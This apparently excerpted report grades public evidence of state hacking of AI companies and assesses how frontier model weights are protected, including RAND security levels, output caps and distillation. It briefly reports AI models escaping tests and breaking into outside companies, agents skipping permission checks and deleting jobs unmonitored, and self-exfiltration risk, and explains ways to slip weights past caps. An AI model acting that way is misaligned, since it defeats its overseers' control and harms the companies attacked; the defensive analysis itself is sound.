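The OpenAI employees who warned about espionage argued that a foreign government could access the company's technology, not that one had done so. The public evidence on whether governments have attacked AI companies falls into four grades of quality.

| Grade | What it rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The target acknowledges the attack and publishes technical details | The target decides what to leave out |
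| Attributed | A government or security firm names the attacker | Outsiders often can't see the best evidence |
| Reported | Journalists cite people they don't name | Readers can't judge how much those people know |
| Inferred | Someone had a motive | Most people with a motive never act on it |

The evidence in each case needs two grades, one for whether the attack happened and one for whether a state was behind it. A company's logs might prove that someone copied a file without showing who did it. News reports often don't separate the two questions, so good evidence of a break-in makes a guess about the culprit seem better supported than it is.

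Attacks on AI companies are also easy to confuse with attacks that use their products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly report that state-backed hackers have used their models to write phishing emails or malware. The victims are usually ministries, banks or arms makers, so most of these reports contain no evidence about the AI company's own security.

### How investigators identify an attacker

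Suppose three companies receive malware that contacts the same server for instructions, and all three samples contain notes in the same language. Analysts would attribute the attacks to one group and name it. They still wouldn't know whether the group was a military unit, a contractor or a gang that sells to anyone. To connect the group to a government, analysts look at what it steals, when its members work and what mistakes they make. Intelligence agencies may also have informants or intercepted messages, but they rarely publish this evidence.

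Some clues about who is behind an attack are much stronger than others. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. One was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which strongly links the account to the phishing. OpenAI also found that the cluster's activity fitted the needs of Chinese intelligence. This is weaker evidence of who was behind it, because other governments and companies may want the same information.

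Weak clues can be persuasive together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links one hacking operation to Russia because an operator spoke Russian, the methods matched earlier reports on a known group, and the targets were mostly connected with Ukraine. An ordinary criminal could also speak Russian, but these hackers spent days taking apart the stolen software of a drone's vision system, which an ordinary criminal would have little use for.

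Investigators can attribute an attack to the wrong group because unrelated attackers may use the same malware, rent servers that others have used, or plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Even when investigators identify the right hacker, he may not have been acting for a state, since some government contractors also steal for their own profit.

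Investigators used to treat skill as a sign that a state was behind an attack, because only a state could afford a large team of experts. Anthropic says skill is no longer a reliable sign. In the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator all used AI to run campaigns that would recently have needed many skilled people. The attacker may also be an AI agent. When one broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI knew whose it was until the company said that models it was testing had escaped, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

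### The cases, graded

| Case | Did it happen? | Was a state behind it? | What the attacker reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Reported, then acknowledged by OpenAI without technical details | Inferred from motive only; OpenAI suspected a private individual | Discussions of how its AI worked |
| Theft of email through Microsoft's cloud, 2023 | Confirmed | Attributed to China | Government email; no known AI secrets |
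| Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 | Confirmed | A suspected China-based group; state direction inferred | Nothing, as far as is known |
| Malicious software in OpenAI's code systems, May 2026 | Reportedly acknowledged by OpenAI | No evidence | Some login credentials |
| Applicants to Anthropic under false identities | Acknowledged by Anthropic without details | Inferred | Not stated |
| Recorder in OpenAI's meeting room, 2026 | Device found; prosecutors' case against the suspect is unproven | Inferred | Unknown |
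| Distillation of Anthropic's models, 2026 | Confirmed | Anthropic blames companies, not a government | The models' answers |
| Bug-hunters' break-in at OpenAI, 2026 | Researchers published it; OpenAI paid them | No | An employee's account, a forum and source code |
| Theft of a closed frontier model's weights | No public confirmation | – | – |

No case in the table combines a confirmed break-in at a frontier AI developer with good evidence that a state was responsible and a known loss of AI secrets.

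### The intruder in OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing two unnamed people, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran the article as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The stolen research secrets could still have been valuable, since engineers discussing a design tend to mention which ideas failed as well as which worked.

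OpenAI executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. According to the two sources, they kept the news from the public because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the intruder was acting alone and had "no known ties" to another country's government, so they didn't see the intrusion as a threat to national security. OpenAI didn't report it to the FBI.

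OpenAI has since acknowledged the 2023 breach. A spokesperson said the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue", according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). OpenAI has not published how the intruder got in, how long they stayed or why it thought they were acting alone.

Malaysia's The Star ran the same article under the headline *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). This headline, which doesn't mention China, fits the evidence better. The article discusses China because some employees feared that it could also steal secrets, and because Chinese hackers had attacked other American technology companies.

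The belief that the intruder was a private individual isn't well supported by public evidence either. Without the FBI involved, OpenAI had to rely on its own investigation and any outside help it hired. A state-backed attacker would want to look like a lone hacker, and "no known ties" may only mean that nobody found any. The best conclusion is that someone stole research secrets and the public doesn't know who.

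### The phishing of OpenAI's staff

In May 2024 a group that researchers call SweetSpecter sent emails to a few OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), each email carried a compressed file called "some problems.zip". Opening the file inside would have displayed what looked like ChatGPT error messages while installing SugarGh0st, a program that lets an attacker control the computer, take screenshots and copy files.

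Proofpoint, an email security company, published its own analysis that month without naming the target. It found that the campaign targeted fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with one leading American AI organisation. Almost all their email addresses seemed to be publicly available. The attackers wanted to reach "technical personnel", and Proofpoint thought they were probably after unpublished information about generative AI.

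OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source. It contacted the employees and found that its existing filters had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. The attackers had also written to personal accounts, which a company's filters don't protect. OpenAI concluded that it had blocked the emails before they reached "employee inboxes", but didn't explain how it knew this about personal inboxes. If an engineer had opened the file on a home computer, the attackers might have stolen passwords that also worked on company systems.

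The target and a security firm both described the attack in detail, which is good evidence that it took place. The link to China is less certain. Proofpoint relied on traces of Chinese in earlier versions of the malware and had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. SugarGh0st is a modified version of an old program that Chinese-speaking attackers commonly use. Cisco Talos, the research group that first described SugarGh0st, took the campaign as a sign that it was spreading to new kinds of target. The new control server's address had also briefly shared a host with one from an earlier campaign, which connects the two campaigns but does not identify a government.

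OpenAI was also cautious, calling SweetSpecter a "suspected China-based adversary", which describes the group's location rather than who it works for. Proofpoint couldn't tie the campaign with high confidence to a particular state objective. The emails went out at about the time Reuters reported that the US government was considering limits on Chinese access to advanced AI. Such limits would give both the Chinese government and Chinese companies a motive for the attack.

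OpenAI traced the attackers' servers and found ChatGPT accounts that had used them. The account holders had asked about software flaws, how to write code, and which file names would get past a filter. So the group was using ChatGPT while trying to break into OpenAI, and its chats helped show what it was doing.

### What companies and governments have confirmed since

There is no clear public record of a company or government confirming a state-backed break-in at a frontier AI developer in 2025 or 2026. In February 2026, Google said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" groups, the industry's term for skilled attackers who are usually state-backed (SecurityBrief UK, *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*, 2026). The statement covers only what Google had observed, and it might not cover an attempt to break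 into a researcher's email, since it refers to attacks on models and products.

The confirmed incidents of 2026 have weak links to states or none. Neither the applicants with false identities at Anthropic nor the recorder at OpenAI has a proven link to a state. In May, criminals put malware into TanStack, a widely used set of programming tools, and the malware reached some of OpenAI's code repositories. OpenAI said the attackers took a limited number of credentials and did not access weights or user data, according to TechnoNovaPlus' *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Cyberattack* (2026), a blog post and a weak source for the details. No evidence links that attack to a state.

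The best-documented state attack on a company that serves frontier models was a 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service. A group that the US government links to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that the attack had been preventable and that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key. The attack wasn't aimed at AI, and nothing suggests that the attackers went on to look for AI models. But keys and logins also protect frontier models' weights, and this group got past such protections at one of the world's largest technology companies.

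No company or government has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a closed frontier model. The two leaks that RAND counted, at Meta and Mistral, came from people who already had a copy of the weights, and neither company blamed a state. Meta had sent its 2023 model to approved researchers, one of whom apparently posted it online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access.

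### What CrowdStrike counted

In June 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that China-linked groups were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored intrusions against the technology sector. This is the most widely quoted statistic on Chinese spying against AI, but CrowdStrike's figures don't support the interpretation in The Washington Times (2026) that the attacks were "especially seeking access to targeted AI assets".

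The count covers April 1, 2025 to March 31, 2026. According to TechInformed, the sector includes computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software. An AI developer could fall under software, but so could a payroll software company, and the published percentages don't separate them. The percentages are also shares of only those intrusions that CrowdStrike observed and could link to a state.

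| Linked to | Share of state-sponsored targeted intrusions |
|---|---|
| China | 58.5% |
| North Korea, except one group | 22% |
| Iran | 14.6% |
| Russia | 4.9% |

CrowdStrike excluded the North Korean group it calls FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, which runs fake IT worker schemes, because the group's volume would have distorted the comparison. In the same report, CrowdStrike attributes 47% of all state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions, in which a person works by hand inside the victim's systems, to this group. If both figures refer to the same kind of intrusion, including the group would lower China's share from 58% to about 31%. It is unclear whether they do, because CrowdStrike's blog post describes the 58% as "targeted" intrusions, while its podcast page describes them as "interactive".

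The number of cases may also be small. The smallest total that produces all four percentages is 41 intrusions, of which 24 would be Chinese, nine North Korean, six Iranian and two Russian. CrowdStrike may have counted a multiple of 41 or a much larger number, and the actual total can't be calculated from the percentages. But if it was 41, two fewer Russian intrusions would have raised China's share to about 62% with no additional Chinese intrusions.

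The descriptions of individual groups also suggest that AI labs are not the main target. CrowdStrike (2026) says one Chinese group concentrated on technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, especially email systems that might give access to government messages. Another tried common passwords at more than 340 mainly American organisations in many industries. A third repeatedly targeted North American technology companies, which could include AI developers, and kept its access to them. The groups also use technology companies to get into the networks of those companies' customers.

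CrowdStrike's blog post says AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for China, an inference from the country's industrial policy. But in its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) stated as fact that the groups were stepping up espionage "to steal the AI capabilities" that China can't build fast enough. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes hacking and rejected what it called smears.

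The 58.5% figure is reasonable evidence that China was the most active state in CrowdStrike's data on technology companies, excluding North Korea's fake IT workers. It doesn't show whether, or how often, Chinese groups attacked frontier AI developers. A figure for those developers would require listing them, counting the state-backed attempts on each in a given year, and recording how many succeeded.

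### Distillation is not a break-in

Much of what officials and companies call the theft of American AI is distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model without permission. The distiller asks questions through the same API as other customers and keeps the replies, without breaking into any systems.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had exchanged more than 151 million prompts and responses with Claude between May and July, the largest such case it had measured. At the peak, they made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. They got Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer and turned the transcripts into training examples for Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved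 to another pool.

Anthropic named six other Chinese companies and gave totals for four of them:

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
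| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

It gave no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. It said that SenseTime had bought recorded conversations from data vendors and that MiniMax had set up a shell company to resell access to American models. The other totals are hard to compare because the campaigns differed in length. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it built up more than three times as fast on average, assuming that the longer campaigns ran for all three months.

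Anthropic is the best source for what happened on its own servers, so the exchanges count as confirmed. It says it attributed the campaigns "with high confidence", but it published little of the evidence that ties the accounts to Alibaba, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Its report includes no reply from Alibaba, which doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the figures. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the Chinese government ordered the campaigns, and a private company that copies a competitor for commercial reasons isn't a state-backed attacker, even if its government welcomes the result.

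Distillation also gives the copier less than theft would. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about. A distiller gets a large collection of answers and has to train a new model on them, which will usually be worse than the original. Anthropic says the new model can still gain dangerous abilities that the questions barely covered, and that the original's safeguards don't carry over.

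Distillation and weight theft need different defences. Encrypting the weights doesn't stop distillation, which uses only the model's outputs, and checking customers' identities doesn't stop a hacker who is already on the server. The 151 million exchanges are therefore a reason to check accounts more carefully, but they don't show that Anthropic's weights are poorly protected.

The line between distillation and intrusion is less clear when distillers use stolen API keys, as Anthropic says they often do. Stealing the key is an intrusion, but the victim is the customer who owned it. Distillation can also expose the distillers' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their users' requests to Claude, apparently without telling them. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a person's movements. Another exposed working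 passwords for a Russian government database. The requests reached an American company, which could describe them only because its staff or software had examined them.

Google has also reported distillation, on a smaller scale. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning, and Google says it detected this in real time. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers, not government hackers.

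In a memo on April 23, 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American AI systems on an industrial scale. China rejected the allegations, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a bill to identify and punish those responsible, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). The memo shows that the US government took distillation seriously, but it doesn't confirm a break-in at any AI company. It also can't support Anthropic's figures for Alibaba, because those cover the months after the memo appeared.

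### The bug-hunters who got into OpenAI

In September 2026, many headlines said that hackers had used Claude to break into ChatGPT. The hackers were three researchers at Hacktron AI, a small security firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes the work as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company pays outsiders who find and report weaknesses.

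The researchers reached an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, an internal discussion forum and information about where the company keeps its source code, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). They also got into the source code and left a harmless proposed change as proof, according to Uko's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* (2026). Hacktron said the code was reached less than 72 hours after the first discovery. OpenAI responded promptly and paid $6,500.

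This was neither a state attack nor a theft. The researchers told OpenAI what they had done and published it under their own names. Their disclosure matters because the label "bug-hunter" proves little by itself. Anthropic's September report describes a criminal who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted.

The case is still useful evidence of what a state could do. Three researchers using a commercial AI model reached the same sort of material as the 2023 intruder, as well as OpenAI's source code. A foreign intelligence service could assign a hundred people to the task and would not tell OpenAI afterwards. But source code and forum posts aren't model weights, which OpenAI says it keeps out of its shared code repository. The researchers' success doesn't show how much harder it would have been to reach the weights.

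### Whether silence means that nothing was stolen

No one has announced the theft of a frontier model. How strongly this suggests that no state has stolen one depends on how likely such a theft would be to become public.

Suppose someone puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights at 20%. If companies would detect half of such thefts and disclose 40% of those they detected, one theft in five would become public. The absence of public reports should then lower the estimate only slightly, to about 17%. If companies would detect 90% of thefts and disclose 90% of those, the estimate should fall to about 4.5%. These percentages are invented, but the real detection and disclosure rates are probably closer to the first pair than most people would assume.

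Successful defence may explain the lack of reported weight thefts. OpenAI blocked the known SweetSpecter emails to its corporate accounts, and a weights file of several terabytes is much harder to smuggle out than a forum post. States may also have made few serious attempts to steal weights. Chinese companies release strong models of their own, and distillation is cheaper and less risky than breaking into a data centre.

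The evidence is also consistent with thefts that no one has detected. Google took more than a year to notice that Linwei Ding was copying its files. The State Department, not Microsoft, raised the alarm about the 2023 email theft. When Anthropic's model broke into three companies during tests in 2026, two of them hadn't noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). AI developers probably watch their weights more closely than those companies watched their networks, but they also face more capable attackers.

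Companies have kept known incidents quiet. OpenAI did so in 2023, and Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) reports that it also declined to disclose that its AI agents had hacked a German website in May 2026. According to KQED, only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI models escaped from tests, but other developers may have had such failures too. American law mostly lets a private company keep a theft of weights secret. When Google announced in 2010 that hackers in China had stolen its intellectual property, it said they had also targeted at least 20 other large companies, most of which never publicly disclosed it.

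Secrets of this kind tend to leak eventually. The 2023 intrusion became public after little more than a year, and a theft of weights would be a bigger story that executives, investigators, lawyers and probably the FBI would know about. The lack of public reports of such a theft is therefore better evidence about models from 2023 than about one that finished training this autumn. The passage of time makes less difference if a theft went undetected, because nobody at the company would know about it.

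Different evidence would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No serious attempt | Intelligence on what states have ordered their hackers to collect |
| Successful defence | Detailed records of blocked attempts; outside testers with a state's skills failing to get the weights |
| Undetected theft | The weights, or a decoy kept beside them, turning up elsewhere |
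| Undisclosed theft | Indictments, filings to investors, reports to a regulator or former employees' accounts |

Matching answers are ambiguous evidence of weight theft. If a foreign model answered a thousand obscure questions exactly as Claude does, mistakes included, its developer might have stolen Claude's weights or trained on its answers. Comparing the two models' weights would usually show which, because models trained separately don't end up with the same billions of numbers. An outsider can make this comparison if the foreign company publishes its weights, but not if a thief keeps them on a military network.

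A company could detect a thief sooner by storing a decoy file that looks like a set of weights, together with a login that no employee has any reason to use. Any attempt to use the login would show that someone had accessed the files. If no one tried the login, that would be weaker evidence that the files were untouched, because a careful thief might recognise the trap.

The best way to tell successful defence from undetected theft is to test how well the company detects theft. An outside team could try to copy dummy files as large as the real weights, without warning the staff who watch the network. If the team got out ten copies, the company's statement that it had found no theft would be strong evidence if it had noticed nine of them, but weak evidence if it had noticed only two. Outsiders could judge this only if the company published the result or at least gave it to a regulator.

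## How well model weights are protected

No company has announced the theft of a closed frontier model, so the best public evidence of how safe the weights are comes from the defences around them. People usually describe those defences on a scale RAND published in 2024, which has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each tier of attacker. A developer at SL3 can probably stop attackers in the lower three tiers but not the upper two.

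### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Logins with a second factor, access logs, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
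| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Fewer people with access, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, confidential computing, limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
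| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone with access, extremely reliable suppliers |

The biggest change comes between SL3 and SL4. State hackers may have a stock of zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. So at SL4, RAND no longer relies on software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and wants the protection built into specialised hardware. In 2024, it considered SL5 not yet possible and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

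RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer failed independently in one attempt out of 10, an attacker would get past two layers in one attempt out of 100 and four in one out of 10,000. The layers are not independent if one administrator can switch off all four, because an attacker could then get past them all by bribing that person.

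The 38 ways of attacking weights that RAND catalogued fall into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw
- stealing or guessing logins
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- eavesdropping and reaching into isolated networks
- physical access, from planting a device to an armed break-in
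- compromising suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Spending more on defenses against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in defenses against another. A company with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a technician who swaps in a malicious cable, since a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. At Security Level 3 (SL3), RAND calls for monitoring the whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

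No official body certifies companies on this scale. RAND offered its lists of measures as a starting point, not a compliance standard, and didn't say which level companies should reach. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An SL3 rating therefore depends partly on the assessor's opinion.

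### Controls on the weights

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the simplest protection is to have fewer copies. A provider still needs several, because every group of servers that handles customer requests must hold the weights in memory. But it can keep copies off laptops, delete those that researchers have finished with, and record where the rest are. RAND places these measures early, at SL2, because a company can't guard a copy it doesn't know about.

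Two-person approval stops an employee from taking the weights alone. Under the system described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else's authorisation. The permission expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account would still need a second person to approve the request.

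RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

A hardened interface makes that dispute less important, because it lets people use the weights without being able to copy them. For example, a researcher testing a model on 500 chemistry questions would send them to a protected machine, which would run the model and return the answers and a score, but not the weights. RAND recommends keeping the interface's code short and simple, since every extra feature is another place where an attacker might find a flaw. This is harder when the interface serves researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need much more detailed output.

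Isolated hardware goes further by disconnecting the machines that store the weights from other networks. A company can do this for a model it is only storing, but customers need access to a model they are paying for. RAND's SL5 measures therefore make an exception for models in commercial use. For these, RAND recommended developing a device like the sealed modules in which banks keep encryption keys. The bank's computers can use a key through the module but can't extract it. A comparable device for AI would take in prompts and return answers without the weights ever leaving it.

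### What a limit on outgoing data can do

Model weights are large, so a company can slow theft by capping how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

| Cap on outgoing data | One terabyte of weights | The same weights compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
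| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

At the 100-megabit cap, a thief who started at 8 p.m. on a Friday would finish by 6 p.m. on Saturday, possibly before anyone had looked at an alert. At 1 megabit, the security team would have three months to notice the theft. A cap only slows the theft, so it is useless if nobody is monitoring for it.

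The last column of the table shows the easiest way to weaken the limit. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and a thief can round these to 4 bits before sending them. The stolen model would usually be a little worse than the original but still very useful.

The cap must also leave room for a company's legitimate traffic. A provider that answers a billion requests a day with about 4 kilobytes of text each would send out 4 terabytes a day, so a cap on the whole service would have to let a terabyte through every six hours. If the provider splits the work among 10,000 servers and caps each at its normal share, a thief who controls one server would need almost seven years to send a terabyte. But a thief who controls all 10,000 could still do it in six hours, and could hide pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary answers.

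The company also has to move its own models, and at 1 megabit a second, a one-terabyte model would take 93 days to reach a new data centre. So there has to be a faster route, which a thief will look for. A thief who controls the software that enforces the cap can raise the cap, which is why RAND wants the limit built into hardware at SL4. Someone who can get into the building can avoid the network, since a terabyte fits on a thumb-sized drive.

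A limit on weights does not prevent distillation. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At 4 kilobytes each, these would total about 600 gigabytes, all sent as ordinary replies to customers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have warned about this method.

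RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Their value probably depends largely on the system, since a storage server that rarely sends data can have a very low cap, but a large fleet of servers serving customers can't have a low cap overall.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on outbound data, which it called preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. It hoped eventually to set them low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still have great difficulty getting the weights out undetected. It didn't publish what the limits were.

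### What the companies have committed to

Almost every company with a frontier safety policy promises to protect its model weights. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that 11 companies' policies covered weight security, while nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In an earlier edition, METR (2025) noted that each developer had committed to stopping more sophisticated thieves as its models became more dangerous. The policies differ in which kinds of thieves they aim to stop.

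| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public documents | ASL-3 standard (2025) and risk report (August 2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework (2025) |
| Attackers in scope | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted state attacks | Depends on the company's own threat models | Depends on the model: about SL2 for help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 or SL4 for speeding up or automating AI research |
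| Attackers excluded | Sophisticated insiders; states using novel attacks | No published list | Any above the chosen level |
| Who checks | The company, with outside auditors and testers | The company, with outside auditors | Mainly Google's internal councils |

Google DeepMind's commitment is the easiest to compare with others because it uses RAND's scale. OpenAI's framework doesn't tie its security requirements to a RAND level, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the company intends to stop a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI did promise to halt development of any model that reached its "Critical" capability level until it had specified good enough safeguards. Both documents date from 2025, and the companies may have changed their practices since.

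All three companies have allowed themselves to do less if their rivals do less. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers, which one company can't control.

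The public can learn little from any of these checks. For its 2025 standard, Anthropic hired outsiders to review the design of its controls and carry out simulated attacks. It said the reviewers had suggested important improvements but did not describe them.

### Anthropic's 2025 standard and the people it left out

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is one step on Anthropic's own scale, which doesn't match RAND's levels. Anthropic activated it in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. The security half of the standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and Anthropic added more than 100 controls to meet that requirement. By then, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, just above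 the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need.

The standard covers "internal employees", but on May 14, about a week before activating it, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders. Sophisticated insiders are those who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Basic insiders can't get into those systems. The categories depend on access rather than skill, so a trained spy without access would count as a basic insider.

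The standard doesn't cover the employees who could most easily steal the weights. Critics complained that Anthropic had weakened it just before having to meet it. In Anthropic's favour, the policy already excluded states that recruited insiders, and two-person approval still applies to people outside the standard's scope. But an engineer who steals the weights to start a company isn't working for a state, and RAND expects a developer at SL3 to stop disgruntled employees. As defined, Anthropic's standard was therefore meant to provide somewhat less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3.

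A separate dispute concerns people who don't work for Anthropic at all. Its models run in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, whose staff maintain the machines. Critics argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own standard, because:

- the standard covers corporate espionage teams
- Amazon and Google both compete with Anthropic in AI
- some of their staff could probably get at machines that hold readable weights

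The critics doubted that the exception for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources covers companies of this size. They replied that it applies to attackers who can develop new kinds of attack using zero-days, and a cloud company's own administrator might not need a zero-day.

Two people at Anthropic gave somewhat different answers. One considered the threat outside the policy's scope after the May amendment. The other thought the standard did cover partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic was well protected against them. Outsiders can't check whether it is. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including insider-threat protection, audit logs and approval before anyone deploys a model, but it hasn't published evidence of how well those controls work.

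The critics have shown that the standard's wording is unclear, but not that Amazon or Google staff could take the weights unnoticed. Confidential computing would do more to resolve the dispute than clearer wording, because it is designed to prevent the people who run a server from reading its memory.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy was stricter about insiders, at least on paper. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now expected its security to cover insider threats. It also recommended that the whole industry guard against insiders, including chief executives, and named SL4 as the level to aim for.

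### The August 2026 risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its protections for model weights didn't cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several zero-days in one attack. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently protected against such attackers. Both statements appear in an appendix to its 186-page risk report, which the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises.

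Anthropic changed its explanation for excluding states from the attackers it aimed to stop. In 2025, it expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't make a state much more dangerous, so it considered stopping states unnecessary. By August 2026, it was saying that neither it nor its competitors could yet stop a state.

Anthropic also expected the problem to get worse, for three reasons. It was adding computing power from several suppliers, some with less mature security than others. AI was improving attackers' abilities faster than companies could improve their defences. And as Anthropic made distillation and misuse through its API harder, stealing the weights would become more attractive by comparison.

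The appendix lists ten controls, including the cap on outgoing data, two-person approval, hardware security keys, a rule that only approved programs can run, and a requirement that administrators of Anthropic's cloud systems log in again every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but removed them from the public version, without identifying which six. One caveat might be, for example, that some servers had no cap on outgoing data. Publishing that would help a thief, but readers can't judge how strong the controls are without the caveats.

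An incident described elsewhere in the document shows why controls designed for people must also cover AI agents. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring didn't cover any of these agents, so the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to prove it.

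Nothing suggests that the agents accessed any weights. But agents that can skip permission checks on sensitive machines have the kind of access that makes human insiders dangerous, and a hacker might be able to give them instructions. A model might also try to copy its own weights out of the company. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 includes this "self-exfiltration" among the dangers it examines, and rates the overall risk of sabotage by that model as very low but not negligible.

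Still, the August document is more candid than anything comparable in the sources on OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits the company with revealing much that it didn't have to. Anthropic's admissions don't show that its weights are less secure than its competitors'.

### The reviews reported in December

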